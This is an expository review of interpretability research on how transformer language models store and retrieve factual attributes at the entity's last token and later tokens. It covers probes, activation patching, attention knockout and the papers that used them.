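# Reading an entity's attributes at its last token or at later tokens in language models

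## Tokens, layers, probes and patching

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model with reasonable general knowledge answers "Apple". The prompt does not mention Apple, so the fact must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and must appear somewhere in the vectors that the model computes between input and output. The model keeps one vector for each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) and updates it at every layer. To find out what a model has stored about Beats Music, a researcher therefore has to choose both a layer and a token to examine. The choice of token matters because the vectors at "Music" and "by" hold different information and affect the answer at different layers.

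*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the Beats Music prompt to illustrate how two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, retrieve facts. Beats Music is the entity, which much of the literature calls the "subject", and Apple is the attribute. Models often split names into several tokens, such as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" for "Pietro Mennea", but if we treat each word here as one token, the positions are as follows.

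| Token | Name of the position | Text its vector can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Beats | first entity token | Beats |
| Music | final entity token | Beats Music |
| is | relation token | Beats Music is |
| owned | relation token | Beats Music is owned |
| by | relation token and last prompt token | Beats Music is owned by |

The token "by" is part of the relation and is also the position where the model produces its next word. In the complete statement "Beats Music is owned by Apple.", the full stop, or statement end, is another position of interest. The attribute has already appeared in the text by that point.

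### One vector per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a starting vector for each token, and then every layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum $x_i^{\ell}$ the residual stream. It describes each layer as reading from the sum and adding its result, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. An attribute that layer 10 writes at "Music" may therefore still be there at layer 30, whether or not anything reads it.

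An MLP works on one position at a time: it takes the vector at "Music" and computes an update for "Music". Researchers often treat it as a kind of lookup memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers stored content. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head adds to position $i$ a weighted sum over the vectors at positions up to and including $i$:

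$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_V W_O$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$ and determine how much position $i$ receives from each position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it receives and in what form.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "by" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities, so "Apple" has to come from that one vector. The word "by" contains no information about Beats Music, and attention is the only channel between positions, so attention must carry something about the entity from the name to "by". This could be the finished attribute, or only the company's identity, with the attribute still to be looked up. Geva and colleagues give an account closer to the first possibility, in which early layers add attributes to the entity's last token, the relation reaches the prompt's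 last token, and attention then extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

### Why word order matters

The condition $j \le i$ in the sum above is the causal mask. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the model adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later position, making its weight exactly zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

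If the Beats Music prompt said "launched in the year" instead of "is owned by", the vector at "Music" would be the same at every layer, because no later token enters into its computation. That vector can therefore hold Apple only as one of many facts about Beats Music, not as the answer to a question that hasn't yet been asked. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) points out that training favours a vector at the name that suits whatever question might follow.

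The mask also explains why researchers look at the end of a name rather than the beginning. At "Beats", the model cannot tell whether the word names a music service or is a verb, and "Music" is the first position that can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 by blocking attention from the last prompt token to all but one of the entity's tokens. When they left the final entity token open, the prediction usually stayed the same. When they left an earlier one open instead, the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

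In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", "Merkel" comes after "mother tongue", so its vector can draw on the relation as well as the name, and the architecture allows the model to compute "German" at that token. The final entity token has the same label in both prompts, but a different amount of text comes before it, so results from one word order may not hold for the other.

Models seem to work somewhat differently when the relation comes before the entity, though less than one might expect. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that information about the entity reached the last token in the same range of layers either way. Blocking attention to the relation did more damage, across more layers, when the relation came first, but they suspect this is because GPT-like models depend heavily on the first token of the text. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts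 in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the relation still affects the last position earlier than the entity does when the relation comes first, though the gap is less obvious. Gurnee and Tegmark put a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before place names and could read the coordinates off the final entity token about as well as without it. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test for latitude can show that latitude is still there but not whether the place's other attributes fade when the prompt asks for latitude.

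### Reading a vector with a probe

The standard tool for reading an attribute from a language model's internal vectors is a probe, a small separate model that predicts a label from those vectors. Belinkov (2021) defines a probe in *Probing Classifiers* as a function $g$ that maps the representation at some layer to a property. A linear probe restricts $g$ to a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

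To build one for birth years, a researcher runs thousands of names through the language model and saves the vector at the final entity token after, say, layer 20. Stacked up, these make a matrix $A$ with one row per person, and the known birth years make a column $Y$. For numeric labels like these the usual choice is ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark also use:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

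The first term asks for accurate predictions and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is there for a reason. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that if one describes the vectors by their principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them), the probe's weight on each component is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

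where cov is the component's covariance with the label, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of examples. With $\lambda = 0$, a direction along which the vectors hardly differ can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a chance correlation. A positive $\lambda$ keeps the divisor away from zero.

For labels that are categories, such as the company that owns a product, the usual choice is logistic regression. It gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and computes

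$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top x + b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^\top x + b_k)}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights so that the correct class gets a high probability. A good probe applied to the vector at "Music" would assign most of the probability to Apple and little to Google or Sony.

Researchers test a probe on entities held out of its training data. They measure accuracy for classes and usually $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, for numbers. But a high score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the real one. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more flexible ones, which is one reason linear probes are popular.

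A layer profile is a plot of probe scores by layer, with the same kind of probe fitted separately at each layer. In the Llama-2 models, for instance, Gurnee and Tegmark found that the accuracy of place and date probes at the final entity token rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The term also covers plots of an intervention's effect by layer, as in the experiments below.

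### Changing a vector and cutting a connection

Unlike a probe, activation patching changes the language model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting an internal vector during one run with the vector from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation.

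Patching takes three runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one of its vectors with one from the Eiffel Tower run. For the running prompt, a suitable donor is "YouTube is owned by", which yields "Google". The patch replaces the vector at "Music" after layer 10 with the vector at "YouTube" after layer 10. The remaining layers then run, and the test is whether the model now answers "Google". The vector at "by" can be copied from one prompt to the other in the same way. Comparing the two patches layer by layer shows at which position a replacement still redirects the answer.

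Patching the whole vector at "YouTube" replaces everything the model has assembled there. At layer 0, patching a one-token name is equivalent to changing the name in the prompt, so the answer changes even though the model has not yet processed anything. A successful patch therefore shows that later computation still uses the entity information at that position, but not that the vector already contained "Google" as a finished attribute. If the patch fails, the vector may never have mattered, or other positions may already have copied the relevant information from it in earlier layers.

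Attention knockout cuts a connection and leaves the vectors at both ends in place. Geva and colleagues, who introduced it for this problem, apply the trick of the causal mask to a pair of positions that would normally be in contact. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ in layer $\ell$, they set

$$M^{\ell,j}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

where $M$ is the mask that the model adds to its attention scores. Stop "by" from attending to "Beats" and "Music" in a band of upper layers, for example, and if the probability of "Apple" collapses, the model needed that connection in those layers. Patching tests what a vector at a given place can do to the answer; knockout tests which route the information takes. The method has a leak, though. Something about Beats Music may have passed to "by" in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore block a window of neighbouring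 layers at once, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J, which reduces the leak but does not close it.

### Decodable and used

Researchers intervene on a language model because a probe may read an attribute that the model itself doesn't use. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is a separate system that a researcher trains afterward on the model's frozen vectors, and its success establishes only that the vectors correlate with the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from an earlier stage of processing that no later stage uses. Such leftovers are likely because information stays in the residual stream by default.

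Even within a single vector, the direction that best predicts an attribute can have little effect on the model's output. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year at the last token of people's names in Llama-2-7B. They then used a form of subspace patching, replacing only the component of the vector along the probe's direction with another person's value. The probe fitted without a penalty matched the birth years in its data most closely, but swapping along its direction barely changed the model's prediction of the decade. A probe with a suitable penalty matched the data less closely, but swapping along its direction moved the prediction towards the other person's decade.

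An attribute can also be decodable at two positions when the model uses only one of them. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row and could decode each character's trait both from the sentences about that character and from the sentences about the next one. To answer a direct question, such as whether anyone in the story is tall, the model used the first copy but not the second, although the second also contained the answer. It did use the second copy for questions about who came after whom. "Used" therefore always means "used to answer this prompt", and a copy that is unused in one task may be essential in another.

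For factual recall, the distinction also involves layers. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched prompts about the capitals of France and Japan, among others, and separated information available at the entity token from information that controls the next word at the last token. The same information can be available at the entity token many layers before it controls the next word.

A comparison of the name, the relation tokens, the statement end and the last prompt token has to measure how accurately a probe can read the attribute at each position, in which layers it becomes readable there, and whether it stays readable. It also has to test whether replacing the vector at each position, or cutting the connections that lead out of it, stops the model from outputting "Apple".

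## How attributes build up at the final entity token

Before the first layer runs, the vector at "Music" depends only on the token itself and, in some models, on its position in the text, so it doesn't identify a particular company. Attention has to bring in "Beats" from the previous position, and the MLP layers have to turn the pair of tokens into facts about Beats Music. Geva and colleagues call this addition of facts "enrichment".

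### Gathering the name

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of the gathering step in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from the vector at one position, including the token at that position and the one before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes can at first recover both "Wars" and the preceding "Star" from the vector, but within a few layers their accuracy on both drops abruptly.

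Feucht and colleagues call this loss "erasure". They found it at the last token of entities in about 5,000 factual prompts, and also at the last token of ordinary words such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The loss is much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the entity is a single token, the token before it stays almost perfectly readable. The loss therefore seems to happen when the model merges several tokens into one unit.

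This evidence is indirect, because a probe's failure doesn't show what replaced the lost information. Erasure is also not specific to names. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out units from 500 Wikipedia articles, multi-token words and named entities made up 45 percent of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7B, but only 5 percent of those from Llama-3-8B.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to test the merging itself. They took English words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token and fed them in as two pieces. If the model merges the pieces, then near the top of the network the vector at the last piece should resemble the vector for the intact word. "Po" plus "or" ends up close to "poor", while "err" plus "or" stays far from "error".

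Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over some 6,400 such pairs, this closed an average of 53 percent of the gap to the vector for the source word, here "poor". For ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", a comparable patch closed only 6 percent.

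They also compared splits that share their first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". Patching the attention output had almost no effect, but patching the layer-1 MLP output closed 53 percent of the gap. So attention supplies a weak signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current token.

Longer words take more layers, but not many more. The vector at the last piece carries enough to close 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models, though its depth varied with how a model encodes position. It takes one to five layers in models with rotary encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position,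 such as GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds signs of gathering in GPT-2's weights alone, where some first-layer heads favour earlier tokens that form a word with the current one, as "sap" does with "iens".

The split-word method cannot handle real names, because "Pietro Mennea" has no one-token version to compare it with. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did study names. It examined how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 ruined recall, but replacing the attention outputs of every layer from 2 onwards with their averages did little harm. In this model, then, the first two attention layers are enough to combine a name's tokens at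 its last token, and the MLPs do most of the remaining computation.

### Counting related words

To track this build-up across many kinds of fact, Geva and colleagues devised a measure they call the attributes rate. They start by multiplying the vector at the final entity token by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token, a projection often called the logit lens. They keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

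They then need a list of words that belong to the entity. For each one, a search algorithm retrieves 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, and they keep those in which the name appears verbatim in the text or a title. They split these paragraphs into tokens and discard duplicates, common words and fragments of fewer than three characters. That leaves roughly 1,100 candidates per entity. For entity $s$ at layer $\ell$ the rate is

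$$\text{rate}_\ell(s) = \frac{|T_{50}(E x_s^{\ell}) \cap A_s|}{50}$$

where $x_s^\ell$ is the vector at the final entity token, $E$ the output matrix, $T_{50}$ the set of the 50 top tokens and $A_s$ the candidate list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random draw would score around 2 percent.

Geva and colleagues ran this on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using only prompts that the model completes correctly. In both models, the rate at the final entity token rises through the layers to nearly 50 percent. From the middle layers upward, it is far lower at the other positions they tested (the first entity token, the token right after the name, and the last prompt token).

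For "iPod Classic", the top tokens in GPT-2 become more specific to the product between layers 25 and 35. At layer 25 they include "Edition", "Ribbon" and "Mini", which would fit almost any product. By layer 35 they include "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple".

Some of this knowledge could have been in the tokens from the start, since "iPod" alone suggests Apple. Geva and colleagues computed the rate for the raw embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before layer 1. The best single token in a name scores 19.3 percent on average in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J, while the average of a name's embeddings scores 4.1 and 11.5 percent. The layers evidently add a good deal, though the single-token baseline is not negligible.

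The rate counts any token that occurs in a retrieved paragraph, whatever its relation to the entity, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half the tokens are correct facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate is also higher for vectors that hold many attributes. The vector at "by" in the Beats Music prompt would score poorly if it held "Apple" and nothing else about the company, so the low rate at the last prompt token is not evidence that the requested attribute is missing there.

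The attributes rate uses the model's own output matrix as its readout, so it needs no training, unlike the probes in the previous section. It therefore can't memorise labels as a trained probe might, but it can only find information that the vector already expresses in the form the output uses. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is only approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that this alone explains the rise in the rate, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still grows in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The approximation does weaken any claim about when enrichment begins, because a low rate at layer 5 may mean that the facts are absent or that they are present in a form the output matrix does not decode.

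### Which parts of the layer add the facts

Geva and colleagues next used a method they call sublayer knockout. At the final entity token, they set the output of either the MLP or the attention sublayers to zero in ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 in GPT-2. The rate fell by about 88 percent without the early MLPs and by less than 30 percent without attention. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

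Geva and colleagues also looked inside the MLP updates. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors stored in its parameters, with weights that depend on the incoming vector. Each stored vector can be projected onto the vocabulary separately. For Beats Music, one of the dominant vectors in layer 20 of GPT-2 promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". They picked such cases by hand and did not count how common they are.

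The modest effect of removing attention is compatible with *Fact Finding*, where early attention was indispensable, because the two experiments measure different things. The attributes rate requires only loosely related words, and a last name token can suggest many of these on its own. *Fact Finding* requires the athlete's sport, which is hard to identify from "Jordan" without "Michael".

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the knockout on 17 models: GPT-2 XL and GPT-J again, smaller versions of GPT-2, and newer models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They zeroed five layers at a time and used a looser version of the measure that also counts tokens close in meaning to a candidate. The early MLPs again mattered most in the GPT models and most Llama models. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention caused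 a marked drop in the measure, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention layers.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion. If early attention assembles the name, blocking it deprives the MLPs of the input they need for the lookup, wherever the facts are stored. The study's tests also give conflicting results. In one based on causal tracing, which restores clean vectors in a run with a corrupted entity name, disabling the most influential attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the recovery by 8 percent, while disabling the most influential MLP layer reduced it by 84 percent. The study does show that the figures from GPT-2 do not hold for all transformers. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, behaves more like the Qwen models than like the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

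### Looking up a single attribute

*Fact Finding* gives the most detailed account of how MLPs might turn a name into a fact. For athletes whose names consist of two tokens, the team at Google DeepMind could replace the gathering step with a plain sum, one vector for the first name plus one for the surname, at a modest cost in accuracy. No linear readout can reliably get the sport from such a sum. For any set of weights $w$,

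$$w^\top x_{\text{Michael Jordan}} + w^\top x_{\text{Tim Duncan}} = w^\top x_{\text{Michael Duncan}} + w^\top x_{\text{Tim Jordan}}$$

If both basketball players score above the threshold for "basketball", at least one of the mixed-up names must too. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step to recognise only the two real players, and MLPs provide one.

The team tracked the lookup with a classifier built from the model's own weights. Much of the information about the sport passes from the name through one attention head in layer 16. Combining that head's matrices with the output scores for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives a three-way linear classifier that needs no training. When applied to the final name token at earlier layers, this classifier labels about 90 percent of athletes correctly by layer 6, and its accuracy levels off around layer 8. It does only slightly worse when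 the input is the name alone, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the text has mentioned sport.

These figures cover only athletes for whom the model assigned the correct sport a probability above 50%.

In Google DeepMind's third post, cutting the connections between MLPs 2 to 6 damaged recall, so the later MLPs build on what the earlier ones compute. The team also measured how much each neuron contributed to each of nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were generally not those that mattered for another. The post therefore rejects the simplest hypothesis, that each relevant neuron in these MLPs detects a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and writes out every known fact about that person at once.

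The researchers found one neuron in layer 5 that fires more for baseball players than for other athletes and raises the score for "baseball", but it was an exception, and most of the computation was spread across many neurons. Probes trained separately at each layer improve fairly smoothly from one layer to the next, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The researchers say they mostly failed to explain the mechanism beyond this. They also studied only three sports in one small model, which is limited evidence for claims about facts in general.

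### When the entity needs no further processing

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, approached the timing from the other end. They asked how early one can stop updating the entity without changing the answer. Their operation, which they call lock, lets the model run normally up to layer $\ell$, then copies the entity's vectors from that layer into every later layer:

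$$O^{(e,\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(e,\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Here $O^{(e,\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ at all the entity's tokens. The entity's representations are held fixed at $O^{(e,\ell)}$ while the rest of the prompt goes through every layer as usual. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the name is fixed first at its embeddings, then at the output of each successive layer. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is $\ell_{attr}$.

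This layer averages 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B (36 layers) over 2,000 prompts per model. For a few prompts, the model must process the entity up to layer 15 or 20. For most facts, though, it would still answer correctly if the upper three quarters of its layers did not update the representation of the name.

Some layers below $\ell_{attr}$ are unnecessary. Hochman and colleagues search for a minimal path, a set of layers that loses the answer if any one of them is dropped. They pass the entity's vectors directly from one layer on the path to the next, and fill the skipped layers with vectors for a different entity, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers are not needed. At each step, the search skips as many layers as it can without losing the answer.

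The resulting paths contain 5.91 steps on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skip at least one layer. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact over several layers without needing every layer.

When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to end after $\ell_{attr}$, they found a different working path for more than 80 percent of the prompts in both models. These alternative paths are longer and end much later, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could splice the start of one path onto the end of the other. The same fact is evidently available through several routes, but they say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative routes when nobody is interfering with it.

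The next test measured how much the vector at the end of a path can do by itself. The figures are the percentages of prompts for which the model no longer produced the right attribute.

| Intervention on the entity's vectors | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the path, then replace the result with another entity's vector in all later layers | 99.50 | 94.95 | 99.40 | 94.35 |
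| Insert the result in all later layers, with another entity's vectors in the earlier ones | 44.50 | 76.60 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Insert the result in the path's layers and all later ones, with another entity's vectors in the skipped layers | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.20 | 64.55 |
| Insert the result in every layer | 37.00 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

The top row shows that the model still depends on the entity's vectors after $\ell_{attr}$. When they are replaced with another entity's vectors, the model almost always loses the answer. So even when $\ell_{attr}$ is early, the other tokens still use information from the entity's vectors after that layer, and those vectors can be copies from layer 5.

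In the second row, the vector fails in nearly half of Llama's cases and more than half of Qwen's when it is the only correct information about the entity, which limits what we can conclude about that copy. Interference may explain some of these failures, because the early layers are sending out facts about the wrong person. But the failure rate is still high in the bottom row, where no wrong person is involved. Those failures may occur because early layers cannot use a vector in the form it takes later.

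A further test suggests that some information moves from the entity to later tokens early. In half of Llama's primary paths and 64 percent of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path has to pass correct information to later tokens as well as update the entity itself. In about 15 percent of all paths, this is already true of layer 0, well before any MLP is likely to have looked up a mother tongue. So $\ell_{attr}$ marks the point after which the entity's own vectors need no more updates, but no single vector necessarily contains everything required for the answer at that point.

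### Why an early vector can be enough

These results differ from the attributes rate, which keeps rising far beyond the first quarter of the layers, mainly because the two methods measure different things. The models also differ, and GPT-2 probably needs more layers to combine the tokens of a name.

Locking the name stops processing only at the name. Later attention heads can still carry information from the frozen vector to the last prompt token, where MLPs process it further. As with any patch, a correct answer therefore does not show that the vector already held the attribute in finished form. Hochman and colleagues claim more than their experiment supports when they describe the attribute as fully available at $\ell_{attr}$.

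We also can't yet conclude that the early vector holds only Merkel's identity and that the lookup happens elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from their paths into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's full name. The model wrote the name at some step in only 13 percent of Llama's primary paths and 9 percent of Qwen's. The vectors may contain the identity in a form this prompt doesn't elicit, but there is no sign that a recognisable name appears before the facts.

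For athletes, part of the lookup is complete early on. The readout that Google DeepMind applied at layer 6 comes from a head in layer 16, so its 90 percent accuracy shows that a component built for a later layer can read an earlier vector, as locking requires. Yet MLPs 8, 11 and 13 still had a large effect on the final scores. The team attributes this to the MLPs amplifying a sport that earlier layers have already found. Amplification makes the model more confident without changing the top-ranked sport, so the lock test, which registers only the top answer, doesn't detect it. In a projection onto the vocabulary, however, "baseball" appears among the 50 best tokens only once its signal is strong enough to outrank thousands of others.

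The test also requires only one attribute, whereas the attributes rate counts dozens. In most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts, the relation comes before the entity, so the vector at "Merkel" may favour the language over other attributes. The few prompts with the opposite order showed no strong trend, although in Llama the entity needed somewhat more layers. A low average $\ell_{attr}$ over mostly relation-first prompts therefore cannot establish that Apple is available at "Music" by layer 5 when the relation follows the name, as in "Beats Music is owned by".

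## How attention carries the attribute to later tokens

The model has to produce "Apple" at "by", however early the vector at "Music" is ready. Geva and colleagues describe the transfer in two steps. First, "by" attends to the other relation tokens and takes in information about which attribute is needed. Then, in the middle and upper layers, "by" attends to "Music", and the heads responsible write "Apple" into the vector at "by". Later studies mostly support this order but have found additional routes to the answer.

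The formula for attention limits how the relation can help. A head $h$ that reads from "Music" adds this to the vector at "by":

$$\alpha^{h}_{\text{by},\text{Music}}\; x_{\text{Music}}\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

Since "is owned by" comes after the name, $x_{\text{Music}}$ is the same for every relation. The head's matrices are also fixed, so the relation can change only the weight $\alpha$, which the head computes by comparing a query from "by" with a key from "Music". A head can therefore send more or less of the same content, but it can't send "Apple" for one relation and "2014" for another. The model can select an attribute during the transfer only by attending to the name more strongly with some heads than with others. Otherwise, several attributes arrive together, and other contributions at "by" have to favour the right one.

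### Blocking the relation and the entity

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers at which information about the entity and the relation reaches the last prompt token. They blocked that token's attention either to the entity's tokens or to all the others, which express the relation, in a sliding window of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the entity's tokens in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

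Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2, instead of across a window of layers, had almost no effect. The relation therefore seems to arrive over several layers.

Part of the 60 percent comes from these models' dependence on the first token of the text, which in many prompts belongs to the entity. When the first token is not blocked, blocking the rest of the entity lowers the probability by at most 40 percent, and blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowers it by less than 5 percent instead of about 20. The two peaks still appear in the same order.

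Another limit is that blocking attention between two tokens doesn't remove information that already passed between them in earlier layers. Information can also travel indirectly, from "Music" to "owned" and then to "by", even when attention between "Music" and "by" is blocked. Geva and colleagues reply that a connection is still critical if blocking it ruins the answer, whatever else has leaked. They are right, but a block that does little damage doesn't show that the connection is unimportant, because the last token may already hold the information needed for the answer.

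The dependence on the entity also appears outside GPT models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) repeats the experiment on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which pass information along the text through a running state instead of ordinary attention. Cutting the flow from the entity to the last token in the late-intermediate layers again lowers the probability of the right answer.

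In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a similar split between the entity and the last token in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They broke the MLP outputs into sparse features, each meant to represent one concept, and traced which features influenced the models' answers to 1,000 factual prompts. About half of the influential features were at the last prompt token, and over 75 percent were at either that token or the final entity token. The features at the entity were concentrated in early layers, and those at the last token in middle-to-late layers.

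A strong flow of information from the entity can accompany a wrong answer as well as a right one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures this flow in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, attention from the entity adds a large vector to the last token both when the answer is correct and when it is a false answer associated with the entity. The vector is smaller only for false answers unrelated to the entity.

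### Extraction events

To test whether attention delivers the attribute itself, Geva and colleagues took the output of each attention layer at the last prompt token and projected it onto the vocabulary on its own. An extraction event occurs at layer $\ell$ if

$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = \arg\max\left(p_N^{L}\right)$$

Here $a_N^\ell$ is the attention output at the last position $N$, $E$ is the output matrix, and $p_N^L$ are the model's final probabilities. In the running prompt, the event occurs when the attention output at some layer, taken alone, ranks "Apple" above every other token in the vocabulary. The extraction rate is the share of prompts for which the event occurs in at least one layer.

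The rate was 68.2 percent in GPT-2, and on average about two layers per prompt extracted the attribute. These extractions occur in the same layers where blocking attention to the entity does the most damage. Geva and colleagues then restricted what the last token could attend to.

| Tokens open to the last prompt token | Extraction rate, GPT-2 (%) | Extraction rate, GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2 | 76.7 |
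| All except the entity | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| The whole entity and the last token itself | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| The final entity token and the last token itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| The last token itself only | 32.9 | 24.8 |

When the last token cannot attend to the entity, GPT-2 does no better than when that token can attend only to itself. Letting it attend to the entity's final token raises the rate to 44.4 percent, and adding the rest of the name does not raise it further. In GPT-J, adding the rest of the name does help, which suggests that the last token gets some of its information from earlier parts of the name.

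Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is centred on the final entity token and the last token. But 44.4 percent is well short of 68.2 percent. Blocking everything else often includes blocking the first token of the text, which may account for some of the gap. Leakage from earlier layers is a likely explanation for the rate of about 30 percent without the entity.

MLPs at the last token can also produce the answer. The answer ranks first in the MLP output of at least one layer for 31.3 percent of prompts in GPT-2 and 41 percent in GPT-J. For some of these prompts, it never ranks first in the attention output of any layer.

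### Selection at the entity token

Geva and colleagues projected the entity's vector onto the vocabulary at each extraction event and found that the answer's rank averaged 999.5. If attention had copied the vector from "Music" unchanged, around a thousand tokens would typically have come ahead of "Apple" in the result. "Apple" comes first, so the heads must have raised it above many other candidates.

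The figure is an average, so a few very poor ranks could inflate it. It also depends on the output matrix, and "Apple" may be more prominent at "Music" than the figure suggests, in a form that this matrix doesn't decode. In that case the heads would still do more than copy the attribute, because they would select it and convert it into a form the matrix can decode.

Some of the work seems to happen in the weights of the heads. For each head, Geva and colleagues computed

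$$G = E^\top W_V W_O E$$

This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "iPod" shows which tokens the head would promote if its input were the raw embedding of "iPod". For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2, these tokens include "Apple". In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at least one head's row for some token of the name. In GPT-2, these mappings involve 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

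The calculation is approximate because real heads read processed vectors, not embeddings. But if it is roughly right, part of the association between iPod and Apple is in the heads that read the name. The attribute may then be easier to find at the last token than at the entity, because the heads help produce it as they transfer information between the two.

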